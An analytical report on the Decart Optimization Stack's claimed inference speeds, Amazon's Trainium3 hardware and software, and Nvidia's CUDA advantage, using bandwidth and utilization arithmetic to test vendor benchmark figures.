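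Experts still improve the results. Hints made GPT-6 Astra's kernels about 24% faster, and in Oliaro and colleagues' project, the agent beat FlashAttention-3 only with the help of a person's questions. The researchers say that person had no technical knowledge that the agent lacked. This may understate the skill involved, since someone who had never tuned a kernel would probably not know which supposed limits to doubt. But if one expert can now direct work that used to occupy a team, a company needs fewer experts to produce the same number of kernels. It may also decide to tune many more kernels, which would offset part of the saving.

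The shortage will probably last longer for Trainium. Models have been trained on much less code for it, and Autocomp and AccelOpt achieved their speed gains on its first two generations. Amazon can give agents its internal documentation and example kernels, and Alibaba's experience suggests this would help a lot, but someone has to write the first good examples for each new chip. A team that can write them is most valuable early in a chip's life, when agents have few examples to learn from.

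## What the Decart Optimization Stack does and what its performance figures show

Decart has published many figures for the speed of the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS) but little about how it works. According to its product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, DOS sits between the model and the chip and tunes the kernels, compilers and runtime to the hardware. The runtime queues users' requests and starts the kernels while the model is running. DOS covers both training and inference, and supports language and video models.

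Decart's fuller list of the stack's contents, given when it launched DOS 2.0 in May 2026, included tools for writing kernels, its own compilers, and "hardware-aware model design", which means choosing a model's structure to suit the chip it will run on. A customer who already has a trained model would have to change it, and probably retrain it, to use the design part. The speeds of Lucy and Oasis may therefore overstate what DOS would do for somebody else's model. Figures for gpt-oss-120b, a language model designed by OpenAI, are a better guide.

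Kernel fusion is about the only specific technique that anyone has publicly linked to DOS. Deutscher reports it in a model that Decart built with the software. The research listed on Decart's website covers video editing, the memory of world models and the jailbreaking of language models, but not DOS, and there does not seem to be a patent or paper on how DOS works internally. Secrecy is normal for software that a company makes its money by licensing, but it means outsiders can only judge DOS by its results.

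Decart's description of DOS would also fit the best free software. vLLM, a widely used open program for serving language models, takes fast kernels from a shared library, fuses others automatically with PyTorch's compiler, and has a runtime that prepares the next batch of requests while the GPU works on the current one. That last change alone improved performance by about 10% on Nvidia's newer chips, according to vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), because the GPU was so fast that it had to wait for the CPU that gives it instructions. If DOS is better, Decart must either do these things better or do them on chips that others have neglected.

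### The headline figures

Decart's main claims for GPUs, TPUs and language models leave out most of what a reader would need to check them.

| Claim | Compared with | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens a second for AI agents | An "industry average" of about 200 | Model, chip, number of chips and users |
| 1,500 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b | Nothing | Chip, number of chips and users |
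| 8 times as many tokens a second on Google's TPU | "Baseline" | Model, TPU generation, baseline software, number of users |
| Responses up to 3 times faster per user on Nvidia GPUs | "Leading systems" | Model, GPU, which systems, number of users |
| More than 100 times better cost efficiency | Nothing | Workload, chip, what counts as a cost |

Readers can partly check some of these figures by working out how efficient the baseline could have been. Software cannot push a chip past its physical limits, so if the model and its number format stay the same, an eightfold gain is possible only when the baseline reached at most 12.5% of what the chip could do. Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e* describes work that started from a much higher baseline, raising MFU from 32% to 63% while serving Google's Gemma 4 31B, which almost doubled the speed. An eightfold gain from that baseline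 would be impossible because it would require an MFU of 256%.

Decart's TPU baseline was therefore much weaker than Sail Research's, or the comparison involved something other than better use of the same chip, such as speculative decoding. Decart may also have measured single-user speed, on which untuned software often does very badly. The claim may well be true, but it would not mean that a competent team already using TPUs could expect eight times the output.

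The 100-fold claims depend on an even weaker baseline. Decart's website advertises "up to 100× more performance from the chips you already run", which is possible only if a chip starts at 1% or less of its peak performance. A chip can run that far below its peak when it serves a language model to one user at a time, but every serious provider already batches requests from many users.

The 100-fold figure may refer mainly to video, where Decart's numbers vary a lot. Contrary Research reports that Decart claims its world models are 10 times as efficient as the alternatives. On its DOS page, Decart says the software cuts the cost of real-time video to 1 cent a second. That is $36 an hour, or 144 times the running cost of 25 cents an hour that Decart has claimed elsewhere. Decart does not explain the difference.

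### Speed for each user and output for each chip

A figure in tokens per second means little without the number of users served at once, because batching raises a chip's total output but slows the response to each user. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives an example in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

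SemiAnalysis, the research firm where the three work, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX that measures this trade-off. The table below shows InferenceX results for gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia's B200. The top row comes from the firm's *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, which used vLLM, and the others come from its comparison of two Nvidia systems.

| Tokens a second per user | Total tokens a second per chip | Estimated output only | Cost per million tokens |
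|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44,489 | 4,900 | $0.011 |
| 155 | 22,825 | 2,500 | $0.021 |
| 243 | 13,355 | 1,500 | $0.036 |
| 330 | 6,328 | 700 | $0.076 |

Multiplying the number of users by their speed gives far less than the totals, so the totals must include input tokens as well as output tokens. Each test request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so output is roughly a ninth of the total. The cost is also per million input and output tokens combined.

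Decart's web page has a similar chart for Nvidia GPUs, with curves labelled "Market average" and "With DOS". Its horizontal axis runs to 1,700 tokens a second per user and its vertical axis to 70,000 per chip. Decart says DOS moves the entire curve, so a chip produces more at every speed and reaches speeds that the average system cannot. This would be more useful than a gain at a single point, since a customer could use the improvement to get faster answers, serve more users per chip, or do some of each.

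The chart does not show which model or GPU was used, or how long the requests were. Its vertical scale is close to that of SemiAnalysis's totals, which suggests that Decart also counted input tokens. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Nvidia GPUs, produced 41 to 47% more tokens per chip than the B200 at the same speeds. If the "market average" includes older GPUs or smaller systems, some of the gap between Decart's curves comes from hardware rather than software.

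Choosing a favourable point on the curve can also produce a very large multiple. Nvidia advertises gains of up to 15 times on gpt-oss-120b from DFlash, an open method of speculative decoding. That figure compares total output at 500 to 600 tokens a second per user, a speed that ordinary generation can barely reach, so the baseline is very small. With the number of users held constant, DFlash made each user's answers 2.3 times as fast on average. Decart's "8 times" and "up to 3 times" could come from either kind of comparison.

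### Can one chip produce 1,500 tokens a second?

The claim for gpt-oss-120b is the easiest to check, because OpenAI has published the model's details. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains 128 small networks, called experts, but uses only four for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model therefore uses 5.13 billion of its 116.83 billion parameters per token. OpenAI stores the experts' weights in a 4-bit format that takes 4.25 bits per weight, including scale factors.

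If all the active weights were in that format, the chip would have to read this much for each token:

5.13 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.73 GB

A chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, like the hypothetical one used earlier, could do that about 1,470 times a second. This is remarkably close to Decart's 1,500, but the calculation is too generous. OpenAI left the attention and output layers in a 16-bit format, as SemiAnalysis's description of the model points out. They account for about 1.54 billion of the active parameters, at two bytes each:

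- attention and output layers: 1.54 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 3.1 GB;
- experts: 3.59 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9 GB.

The total is about 5 GB per token, which limits the speed to about 800 tokens a second. Decart's figure of 1,500 is nearly twice that. It is presumably the speed for one user, since the same rate shared among many would be poor for a modern GPU. Decart must have used a faster chip, several chips, smaller number formats or speculative decoding, and probably more than one.

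The chip and the number of chips matter most. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, according to Shan and colleagues, so one has 8. Without any delays, one could in theory reach about 1,600 tokens a second, and eight could reach 12,800. Real systems achieve a small fraction of this. Baseten, an inference provider, splits gpt-oss-120b across eight B200s because that gives the fastest responses. It describes 400 to 500 tokens a second, under 4% of the theoretical limit, as a leading result when the model came out.

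At these speeds, most of the time goes into starting and coordinating thousands of small kernels, not into reading weights. Good software could therefore make generation several times faster before reaching any physical limit, and a claim of 1,500 tokens a second on eight GPUs would not be surprising. Serving one user this way would be expensive, though, because each chip would produce only about 190 tokens a second.

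Other unknowns also affect the single-chip ceiling. The conversation cache lowers it by adding to the memory traffic, and with this model the cache grows by about 37 kilobytes per token if it uses 16-bit numbers. Speculative decoding raises the ceiling, but by less than it would with a dense model, because each token being checked can use different experts. A pass that checks three tokens may have to read three sets of experts.

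| Setup on the hypothetical chip | Data read per token | Ceiling, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| All active weights at 4.25 bits | 2.7 GB | 1,470 |
| Weights as OpenAI published them | 5.0 GB | 800 |
| The same, 10,000-token conversation | 5.4 GB | 750 |
| The same, 131,000-token conversation (the model's limit) | 9.8 GB | 410 |
| Published weights, short conversation, three tokens per pass | 2.9 GB | 1,360 |

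The bottom row assumes that every guess is right, that guessing takes no time and that no two tokens share an expert. So 1,500 tokens a second is possible with well-known methods and is weak evidence of Decart's skill. The same speed on one B200 would be extraordinary, and on eight it would be very good.

### What others have measured

Nobody outside Decart appears to have published a test of DOS. InferenceX uses community serving software, and Decart's is proprietary. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares companies that sell access to the model, but Decart was not among the 15 providers it covered in November 2026. Amazon has presumably run its own tests, but it has not released any for GPUs or TPUs.

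Decart's "industry average" of about 200 tokens a second was realistic if it referred to gpt-oss-120b. In October, Artificial Analysis listed speeds for 16 services running that model, with a median of 200 tokens a second. But a typical provider is not trying to be the fastest. Many run large batches to keep their prices low, and could offer faster answers if customers paid for them.

The fastest service, Cerebras, reached about 1,650 tokens a second. It makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps data in very fast memory on it. SambaNova and Groq, which also designed chips for fast inference, reached 701 and 473, and Microsoft's Azure came next with 379. If Decart's claimed 1,600 is for the same model, it would roughly equal Cerebras using chips that any large cloud company can buy or already owns, and would be about four times as fast as Azure. That would be more impressive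 than beating the average eightfold, and Decart could easily have had it confirmed by offering Artificial Analysis a public service to test.

Open-source software for GPUs has been catching up. vLLM's developers, working with Nvidia, reported in February that they had raised the maximum output of gpt-oss-120b on Blackwell GPUs by 38% and its top speed for one user by 13%. Their changes improved the whole curve of total output against speed per user, as Decart says DOS does, but the gains were much smaller than those Decart claims. gpt-oss-120b later reached 500 to 600 tokens a second per user with DFlash on eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. DFlash works with both vLLM and SGLang, the other leading open-source program.

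In August, LMSYS (2026), the research group behind SGLang, reported raising the speed of a single request on Blackwell from 288 to 606 tokens a second. A different speculative decoder raised it to 1,120, with each pass through the large model yielding almost ten tokens on average. Generating more than 1,000 tokens a second on Nvidia's GPUs therefore no longer requires secret software, but these results don't show whether DOS is faster, because speeds for different models are not comparable.

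Shan and colleagues ran a test closer to Decart's claim of responses up to three times as fast as leading systems. Their engine for Nvidia GPUs, TileRT, compiles all the steps of generating a token into one large kernel that stays on the chip, which avoids repeatedly starting new kernels. On GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model, it reached 340 tokens a second for one user with eight B200s. The best earlier result was 181, on a GB300 system using a number format with fewer bits. TileRT was three times as fast as the best earlier result in the format it used.

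A threefold gain over good software is therefore believable. But TileRT could serve only one request at a time, and its total output was lower, at 160 tokens a second per GPU compared with about 240 for a conventional system serving 12 requests at 154 tokens a second each. It also needs a lot of new engineering for each model. Decart claims to improve speed and total output at the same time, which is harder, and it has not published the measurements that would show whether it does.

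### Cogito

Decart also sells access to other companies' open language models through Cogito, a service that runs on DOS. Decart says Cogito uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so customers can get computing capacity even when GPUs are scarce. Cogito is the best public evidence that DOS works with language models on more than one kind of chip, though it is less useful as evidence of speed.

On 3 December 2026, Decart's documentation still listed a throughput of 70 tokens a second for every model. This was a uniform target while the company tuned how Trainium and GPU capacity expands with demand. Customers can get speeds above 1,000 tokens a second only through the sales team. The service's home page shows a simulated race between Cogito and a typical provider.

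Decart compares Cogito's premium speed of 1,000 tokens a second with two baselines. On its home page, Decart gives a typical provider's speed as 200, which makes Cogito about 5 times as fast. In its *Overview* of the service, it gives 70, which makes Cogito 14 times as fast. Another provider, Together, publishes that lower speed for models like Llama 70B. At 8 bits, a dense model of that size has to read about 70 GB of weights per token, 14 times as much as gpt-oss-120b. If Decart reached its premium speed on gpt-oss-120b, the choice of model could account for the whole 14-fold difference. Cogito's standard service runs at 70 tokens a second, the same speed as the typical provider in the *Overview*.

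The model behind Decart's 1,500 figure, gpt-oss-120b, is not on open sale either, so anyone who wants to time it has to ask Decart for access first. In late November, Decart's *Model catalog* offered only Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 for immediate use and asked customers to contact the sales team about gpt-oss-120b and two other models. In June, Decart's *GPT-OSS 120B* page said the public service did not yet have capacity for the model.

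It is hard to tell how much of the work each kind of chip does. Cogito serves Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia B300s in Amazon's cloud and GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A preview version of Kimi runs on TPUs but accepts only 9,216 tokens of context, compared with 256,000 on the GPUs. That is enough for a short conversation but not for most coding agents, which Cogito is meant to serve. The catalogue lists Trainium among the service's chips but doesn't name a specific model that runs on it.

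Decart also says it may move work between types of hardware and that the output is "bit-identical either way". This would be unusual, because different chips tend to add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next word a model produces.

A TPU version of Kimi with a short context is still evidence of portability, since getting a trillion-parameter model to run on a second kind of chip takes work. But free software can be portable too. AWS's *GPT-OSS Model Recipe*, last updated in July 2026, explains how to serve gpt-oss-120b with vLLM on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Amazon could therefore already run popular open models on its own chips without DOS, so it stood to gain mainly better performance from Decart.

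## Amazon's Trainium chips and Decart's work on them

Trainium gives programmers direct control over where data sits on the chip and when it moves. Experts can use that control to get close to the advertised speed, but code that uses it badly can be many times slower, so specialists like Decart's are valuable to Amazon. But nearly all of Decart's published results on Trainium are for its own video models, not the language models that most people run.

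### Inside Trainium3

A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, four on each of two pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. Each core contains several engines that work at the same time. The tensor engine multiplies matrices. The vector engine handles operations where each result depends on many inputs, such as normalization. The scalar engine handles operations where each result depends on one input, such as activation functions. A fourth engine, GpSimd, runs custom operations.

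The tensor engine is a grid of 128 by 128 small calculating units, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*. With 8-bit numbers, each unit does four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, and there are 2.4 billion cycles a second:

128 × 128 × 8 × 2.4 billion ≈ 315 trillion calculations a second

Eight cores therefore reach the advertised 2.52 quadrillion calculations a second, or 2.52 petaflops. The vector and scalar engines each do only about 1.2 trillion calculations a second, less than 1/250 of the tensor engine's rate, and can easily slow it down. For Trainium3, Amazon gave the vector engine an instruction that calculates exponentials four times as fast as the scalar engine does. This should help with attention, where exponentials are also a bottleneck on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

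The table compares Trainium3 with the previous generation, using figures from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculations a second | 1.30 quadrillion | 2.52 quadrillion |
| 16-bit calculations a second | 0.67 quadrillion | 0.67 quadrillion |
| Main memory | 96 GiB | 144 GiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s |

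AWS's guide for NKI programmers lists a slightly lower memory bandwidth for Trainium3, 4.7 terabytes a second. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers is almost no faster on Trainium3 than on the older chip, so the owner of a 16-bit model has to convert it to 8 bits to benefit. Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers is no faster than on 8-bit ones, although 4-bit numbers take up less memory.

Besides its share of main memory, each core has 32 MiB of fast memory, called SBUF, and another 2 MiB where the tensor engine adds up its results. Software manages the fast memory, as AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* explains for the similar cores of Trainium2. The compiler or the programmer has to order every transfer, and dedicated data-movement engines carry it out. In an ordinary processor, a cache automatically keeps recently used data close by.

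An example shows how much depends on those transfers. One tensor engine instruction can multiply a 128 × 512 matrix by a 512 × 512 matrix. This takes 67 million calculations, and at 8 bits the two matrices fill about 328 kilobytes. If the core fetched both from main memory every time, using an eighth of the chip's bandwidth, the times would be:

- calculating: 67 million ÷ 315 trillion a second ≈ 0.21 microseconds;
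- fetching: 328 KB ÷ 0.61 TB/s ≈ 0.53 microseconds.

The tensor engine would be busy at most 40% of the time, even if the core fetched the next matrices while it multiplied the current ones. If the program keeps the larger matrix in SBUF and fetches only a new small one each time, each fetch takes about 0.11 microseconds and the engine never waits for it. (This ignores the traffic for results and scale factors.) SBUF has room for about 100 such pairs of matrices, so there are many possible plans for what to keep, and the chip does not select one automatically.

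Amazon sells access to Trainium3 chips in groups it calls UltraServers. The larger kind has 144 chips, with four in each of its 36 servers, according to AWS. One level of switches connects the chips within a server and another connects the servers, so every chip can exchange data with every other. This particularly benefits mixture-of-experts models, since the experts a token needs may be on different chips. But a chip can exchange data with the others only about half as fast as it can read its own memory, so software still has to limit that traffic.

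### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

Trainium3 was still the newest generation in general use in early December 2026. Trainium3SR, which Amazon announced on 1 December, was available only as a limited preview. It pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that holds its data in SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and the SRAM chip generates the answer, which takes a lot of reading from memory. Dotson reports that Amazon's Ergo model reaches 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

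Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, according to Xie and colleagues. With 8-bit weights and one token per pass, generating 2,200 tokens a second would require reading 121 terabytes a second, equal to the combined main-memory bandwidth of 25 Trainium3 chips. Better kernels alone could not have achieved that speed on a few ordinary Trainium3 chips. The SRAM chip will presumably need its own kernels, and writing them is an obvious early task for Decart's engineers.

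Amazon also gave more details of Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. In the keynote that Haranas reported, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said it will have twice Trainium3's memory and be twice as power-efficient. Up to 1,152 of the chips will work as one closely linked system, eight times as many as in the largest Trainium3 UltraServer, according to 智东西. Garman also promised ten times Trainium3's computing performance, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers. Trainium3 runs no faster below 8 bits, so the gain will probably be smaller for models that stay at 8 bits.

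### From PyTorch code to a running program

Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium, takes a model written in PyTorch or JAX, a similar framework from Google. Its traditional compiler goes through the code once, records the operations, fuses those it can, and plans the work and data transfers for each core. This works best when input sizes are fixed and the order of operations does not depend on the data. The runtime then loads the finished program onto the chip and starts it whenever a request arrives.

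To make the low-level changes themselves, developers write kernels in NKI instead of relying on the compiler. Amazon released NKI in 2024, two years after the first Trainium chips. In Hong and colleagues' 2025 tests on first-generation Trainium, NKI kernels generated by Autocomp were on average 13.5 times as fast as compiled PyTorch code for the same operations and 1.36 times as fast as Amazon's hand-optimized kernels. If both averages cover the same operations, Amazon's kernels were about ten times as fast as its compiler's output. The operations were tutorial examples, and the compiler has probably improved since then.

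An NKI programmer chooses what to keep in SBUF and also has to arrange the numbers in the order the tensor engine needs. For 8-bit multiplication on Trainium3, each group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, and the program has to bring together sets of four numbers that were 128 positions apart. The scale factors go in particular rows of SBUF and leave most of the neighbouring rows empty unless the programmer packs several sets together. A mistake in the arrangement gives wrong answers. Some simple operations can run on either the vector or the scalar engine, so the programmer can choose whichever is less busy. A poor choice of engine only makes the kernel slower.

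Amazon's largest customers do this work too. At re:Invent 2025, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic demonstrated how to optimize a real kernel, according to the published summary of the talk, *AWS Trn3 UltraServers*.

### What TorchNeuron changed

PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This is called eager mode, and it makes mistakes easier to find. Neuron's older PyTorch software instead collected operations into a graph and ran them later. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes how researchers had to add special commands to their training code and replace PyTorch's usual tools for splitting a model across chips. Many people who had written their code for Nvidia's chips found this too much trouble.

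Amazon introduced TorchNeuron in 2025 to remove most of that work. It makes Trainium a standard PyTorch device, so in principle a developer only has to replace "cuda" (Nvidia's programming platform) with "neuron" where the code chooses a chip. TorchNeuron supports eager mode, PyTorch's own compiler and its multi-chip tools, and programmers can still add NKI kernels. AWS describes TorchNeuron as a public beta for Trainium2 and Trainium3.

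Chen and Patel's colleagues at SemiAnalysis tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in October 2026. They liked it but ran into a couple of bugs, and they thought it was still far less mature than Nvidia's software. They were mainly interested in training, where researchers constantly try new model designs and use many different functions. The designs of models in commercial use change more slowly, so an expert team can spend longer tuning each one.

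Trainium3 was already performing well at inference when Amazon announced the deal. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on servers with different chips. At every response speed tested, Trainium3 performed better for its cost than all the other chips except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, although its time to first token still needed improvement. The test used vLLM, so DOS has to improve on software that is already competitive.

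TorchNeuron and DOS solve largely different problems. TorchNeuron makes it easier to get a model running on Trainium. The model may still run slowly, and DOS is supposed to fix that.

### How Decart came to Trainium

Decart ran its models entirely on Nvidia GPUs until the summer of 2025, when an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference and Decart agreed to test Trainium. The tests went better than expected, and Amazon invited Leitersdorf to demonstrate the system at re:Invent in December. The invitation came 26 days before the demonstration, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*, and Decart started preparing with only 12 days left.

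Leitersdorf said Amazon would not accept anything that worked "only 99.9% of the time". Decart set up 16 backup systems to cover even the loss of Amazon's entire server farm. In the five-minute demonstration, Decart's software transformed Leitersdorf's appearance live on screen.

The 26 days were for the demonstration, and work on moving the model had begun months earlier. That was still fast for a whole model, since an expert at Meta needed two to eight weeks to write a single kernel for a new platform. In December 2025, TechBriefly reported that Decart's Lucy model had reached up to 40 frames a second on Trainium2 and that Decart was still optimizing it for the newer Trainium3.

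Decart's models went on sale through Bedrock the same month, and the company joined the Amazon Partner Network, a programme for companies that sell products to AWS customers.

### Faster video at a lower cost

Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart's video had reached at most 26 frames a second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. Those rates equal about 38 milliseconds per frame on the GPU and 10 on Trainium, if the system processes one frame at a time. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) gives Decart's figures for an early test as 40 and 10 milliseconds. These are probably the same results, so they do not independently confirm the frame rates.

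A camera that films 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The GPU system was slightly too slow to keep up, while the Trainium system finished each frame with more than 20 milliseconds to spare. Leitersdorf conceded that people would barely see the difference, but thought it could matter for the safety of robots and self-driving cars. Decart could also use the spare time to serve more viewers with the same chips or to run a larger model.

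The saving in cost was smaller than the gain in speed. Decart's statement on AWS's website gives up to four times the frame throughput and twice the cost efficiency in early tests. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) puts it as four times the speed at half the cost of GPUs. If the cost is per frame, the hourly cost of the Trainium system compared with the GPU system was:

4 times the frames × half the cost per frame = twice the cost per hour

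Decart therefore probably used more chips, or more expensive ones, in the Trainium system. A customer who cares about cost gets a twofold gain from these results, and even that depends partly on the price Amazon sets for Trainium.

### How much was due to Decart's software?

Decart has not named the GPU or published the number of chips, the number format or the video resolution. If the GPU was Nvidia's H100, Decart was comparing a three-year-old chip with one that Amazon had just put on sale.

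Decart also changed the model, adapting its architecture to Trainium's design, according to the company's May 2026 funding announcement. To separate the effects of the chip and the model, Decart would have to run both the old and the adapted model on both kinds of chip, with well-tuned software each time. The adapted model might also be much faster on a GPU, or the old one might already have been fast on Trainium, but Decart has published neither result.

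If Lucy really went from 40 frames a second on Trainium2 to about 100 on Trainium3, the newer chip could have at most doubled the speed, to 80, assuming the same model, number format and number of chips. The rest would then have come from Decart's improvements to the software or the model. But if Decart also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, peak arithmetic speed rose almost fourfold, and the hardware could account for the whole gain.

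The best evidence for the quality of Decart's work came from Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna Labs and now an Amazon vice president. He said in Decart's announcement that Lucy2, the successor to the version demonstrated in 2025, "exceeds 80% Model FLOPS Utilization" on Trainium3. Bshara was in a position to know, but he was promoting his own chip, and he later led Amazon's negotiations to buy Decart.

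An MFU of 80% is very high, but it is easier to reach with video than with a language model that generates one token at a time. A frame contains many tokens, which the chip can process together like a large batch. Decart could also choose a model design with a larger proportion of big matrix multiplications, which raises MFU whether or not it improves the video.

Bshara did not say which peak speed he meant. If Lucy2 uses 16-bit numbers, 80% of the chip's 16-bit peak is only about 21% of its 8-bit peak. Decart would have used the hardware well for that format, but might still run the model much faster by switching to 8 bits. If the model already runs at 8 bits, perfect software could make it at most a quarter faster on the same chips.

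Lucy2's speed is also partly due to the chip. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told Amazon that it can sustain 80% utilization over long training runs without overheating. Bshara praised Decart for adopting Amazon's newest software libraries, so the speed also depends partly on code that Amazon's engineers wrote.

Lucy2 shows that Decart's engineers can get excellent performance out of Trainium when they control the model's design. There is much less evidence for language models. Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026) reports that Decart's technology lets Amazon's chips process more tokens per unit of electricity, but gives no figure. Decart does not seem to have published the speed of any named language model on Trainium.

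### Annapurna Labs

Bshara was born in Haifa, grew up in Tarshiha in northern Israel and studied at the Technion, as the Leitersdorf brothers later did. He joined the chip company Galileo, which Marvell Technology bought for $2.7 billion, and became vice president of technology at Marvell Israel. In 2011, he founded Annapurna Labs with Avigdor Willenz and another partner. Amazon bought it in 2015 for $375 million, according to Globes, or $350 million, according to Calcalist.

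Annapurna designed processors for cloud computing before moving on to AI chips. Bshara still helps to lead it and is the most senior Israeli at Amazon. Since a reorganisation in December 2025, Annapurna has been separate from AWS, with its own profit and loss accounts. It is part of an organisation led by Peter DeSantis, who reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. DeSantis is also in charge of Amazon's own AI models, so he could assign Decart's engineers to both the chips and the models that run on them.

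### What Decart's team might do at Amazon

Amazon has said only that it wants to improve inference and the performance of its custom chips. It has not published a plan for combining DOS with Neuron, so what follows is inferred from how the software and chips work.

The quickest step would be for Amazon to add Decart's kernels to Neuron's libraries. Customers whose models use the operations these kernels perform would get the extra speed without changing their code, if the kernels can handle their input sizes. Kernels written for Lucy may be too specialised, since Decart only had to make them work for its own model. Amazon would also have to decide whether to publish the kernels, because TorchNeuron is open source and DOS is proprietary.

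Changes to the compiler could help more customers, including the many who will never write a kernel. Decart's engineers might, for example, turn a method they use by hand for arranging data in SBUF into a rule that the compiler applies to any suitable model. This would take longer, because a rule that speeds up one model can slow down another or give wrong results. But the tenfold gap that Hong and colleagues' results imply for first-generation Trainium suggests there was a lot to gain.

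Decart's experience designing models for particular chips could also help with Amazon's own models. Ergo already uses an unusually simple activation function, which Xie and colleagues say saves a multiplication and is easier to fuse with neighbouring operations. Decart's engineers could suggest similar design choices before Amazon trains its next model.

Decart's engineers could also advise on future chips, since people who write kernels know which missing instructions or memory shortages lose them the most time. They are probably too late to change much in Trainium4 if it is to enter service in the second half of 2027. Amazon was still refining the chip's circuits in 2026, when AI agents ran hundreds of experiments and made an important circuit 30% more energy-efficient in less than a week, according to 智东西. But changing how the cores or memory work would be a much bigger job. Any major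 influence from Decart would more likely appear in the generation after Trainium4.

Some of the work could carry over to Inferentia, the older line of chips that Globes named alongside Trainium, because Inferentia2 and the first Trainium have a similar design. But TorchNeuron does not support Inferentia, and Amazon's newest product for fast inference is a version of Trainium3, so Inferentia is likely to be a low priority for Decart's engineers unless Amazon is planning an unannounced new generation.

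## Nvidia's software advantage and how far Decart could reduce it

A Trainium3 chip costs $20,000 to $25,000 and a comparable Nvidia GB200 costs about $53,000, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Nvidia's chip does more work, so the real gap is narrower. Trainium3 has a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes a second, compared with 8 terabytes a second for a B200, the type of GPU in a GB200. If the $53,000 covers one GPU, Trainium3 is 23 to 38% cheaper per unit of memory bandwidth.

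That is still a large saving, yet most AI developers have stayed with Nvidia. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that "virtually all AI thus far" had run on Nvidia's chips, but that "a new shift has started", according to Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026). Software is one of the main reasons customers stay. A cheaper chip only helps them if it saves more than switching costs.

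### What CUDA consists of

CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007, lets programmers write code for its GPUs in an extended version of C++. In discussions of Nvidia's advantage, "CUDA" usually also means the libraries, tools, skills and research code that have developed around the language. Some of these are much harder for a rival to match than others.

Nvidia's libraries contain tuned kernels for common operations, and a PyTorch user runs them without needing to know they exist. PyTorch has thousands of operations, according to Lattner, and a rival needs a fast version of every one that its customers use. Even Google's XLA compiler typically calls Nvidia's libraries when it runs on a GPU, partly because most of the work on XLA went into making it fast on TPUs, and partly because the libraries are hard to beat.

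Nvidia's lead in tools is less clear. A profiler records what each part of a chip is doing over time, so programmers can see what is slowing their code. Chen and Patel thought Trainium's profiler was much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. They also praised Amazon for dedicating up to 80,000 physical cores to automated testing, which they had struggled to get other AI chip makers to do properly.

Far more engineers have used CUDA than NKI, so a company that adopts Trainium has to train its staff or recruit from a small pool. Amazon has the same problem and hired the engineer who led Google's work on running PyTorch natively on TPUs.

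Research code may be the hardest part of Nvidia's software advantage to match, because it depends on the habits of thousands of people who work for neither company. Researchers mostly write and test their code on Nvidia's chips, so a new method works there on the day they publish it. Users of other chips have to adapt it themselves or wait for someone else to do it. Each recent version of FlashAttention, for example, targeted a particular generation of Nvidia GPUs.

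### Costs that customers pay once and costs that recur

A company moving from Nvidia to Trainium pays some costs only once. Others return whenever it adopts a new model.

| Task | When the customer pays | What can lower the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing CUDA-specific code | Once per codebase | TorchNeuron |
| Training engineers | Once, then for new staff | TorchNeuron, documentation |
| Writing operations that Trainium lacks | With each model design that needs them | Amazon's libraries, AI agents |
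| Tuning for speed | With each new model design or chip generation | DOS, kernel specialists, AI agents |
| Checking that outputs are still correct | With each model and major software update | Automated tests |

*Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that TorchNeuron, which Amazon opened to all developers in October 2026, has already reduced the one-off work of rewriting code.

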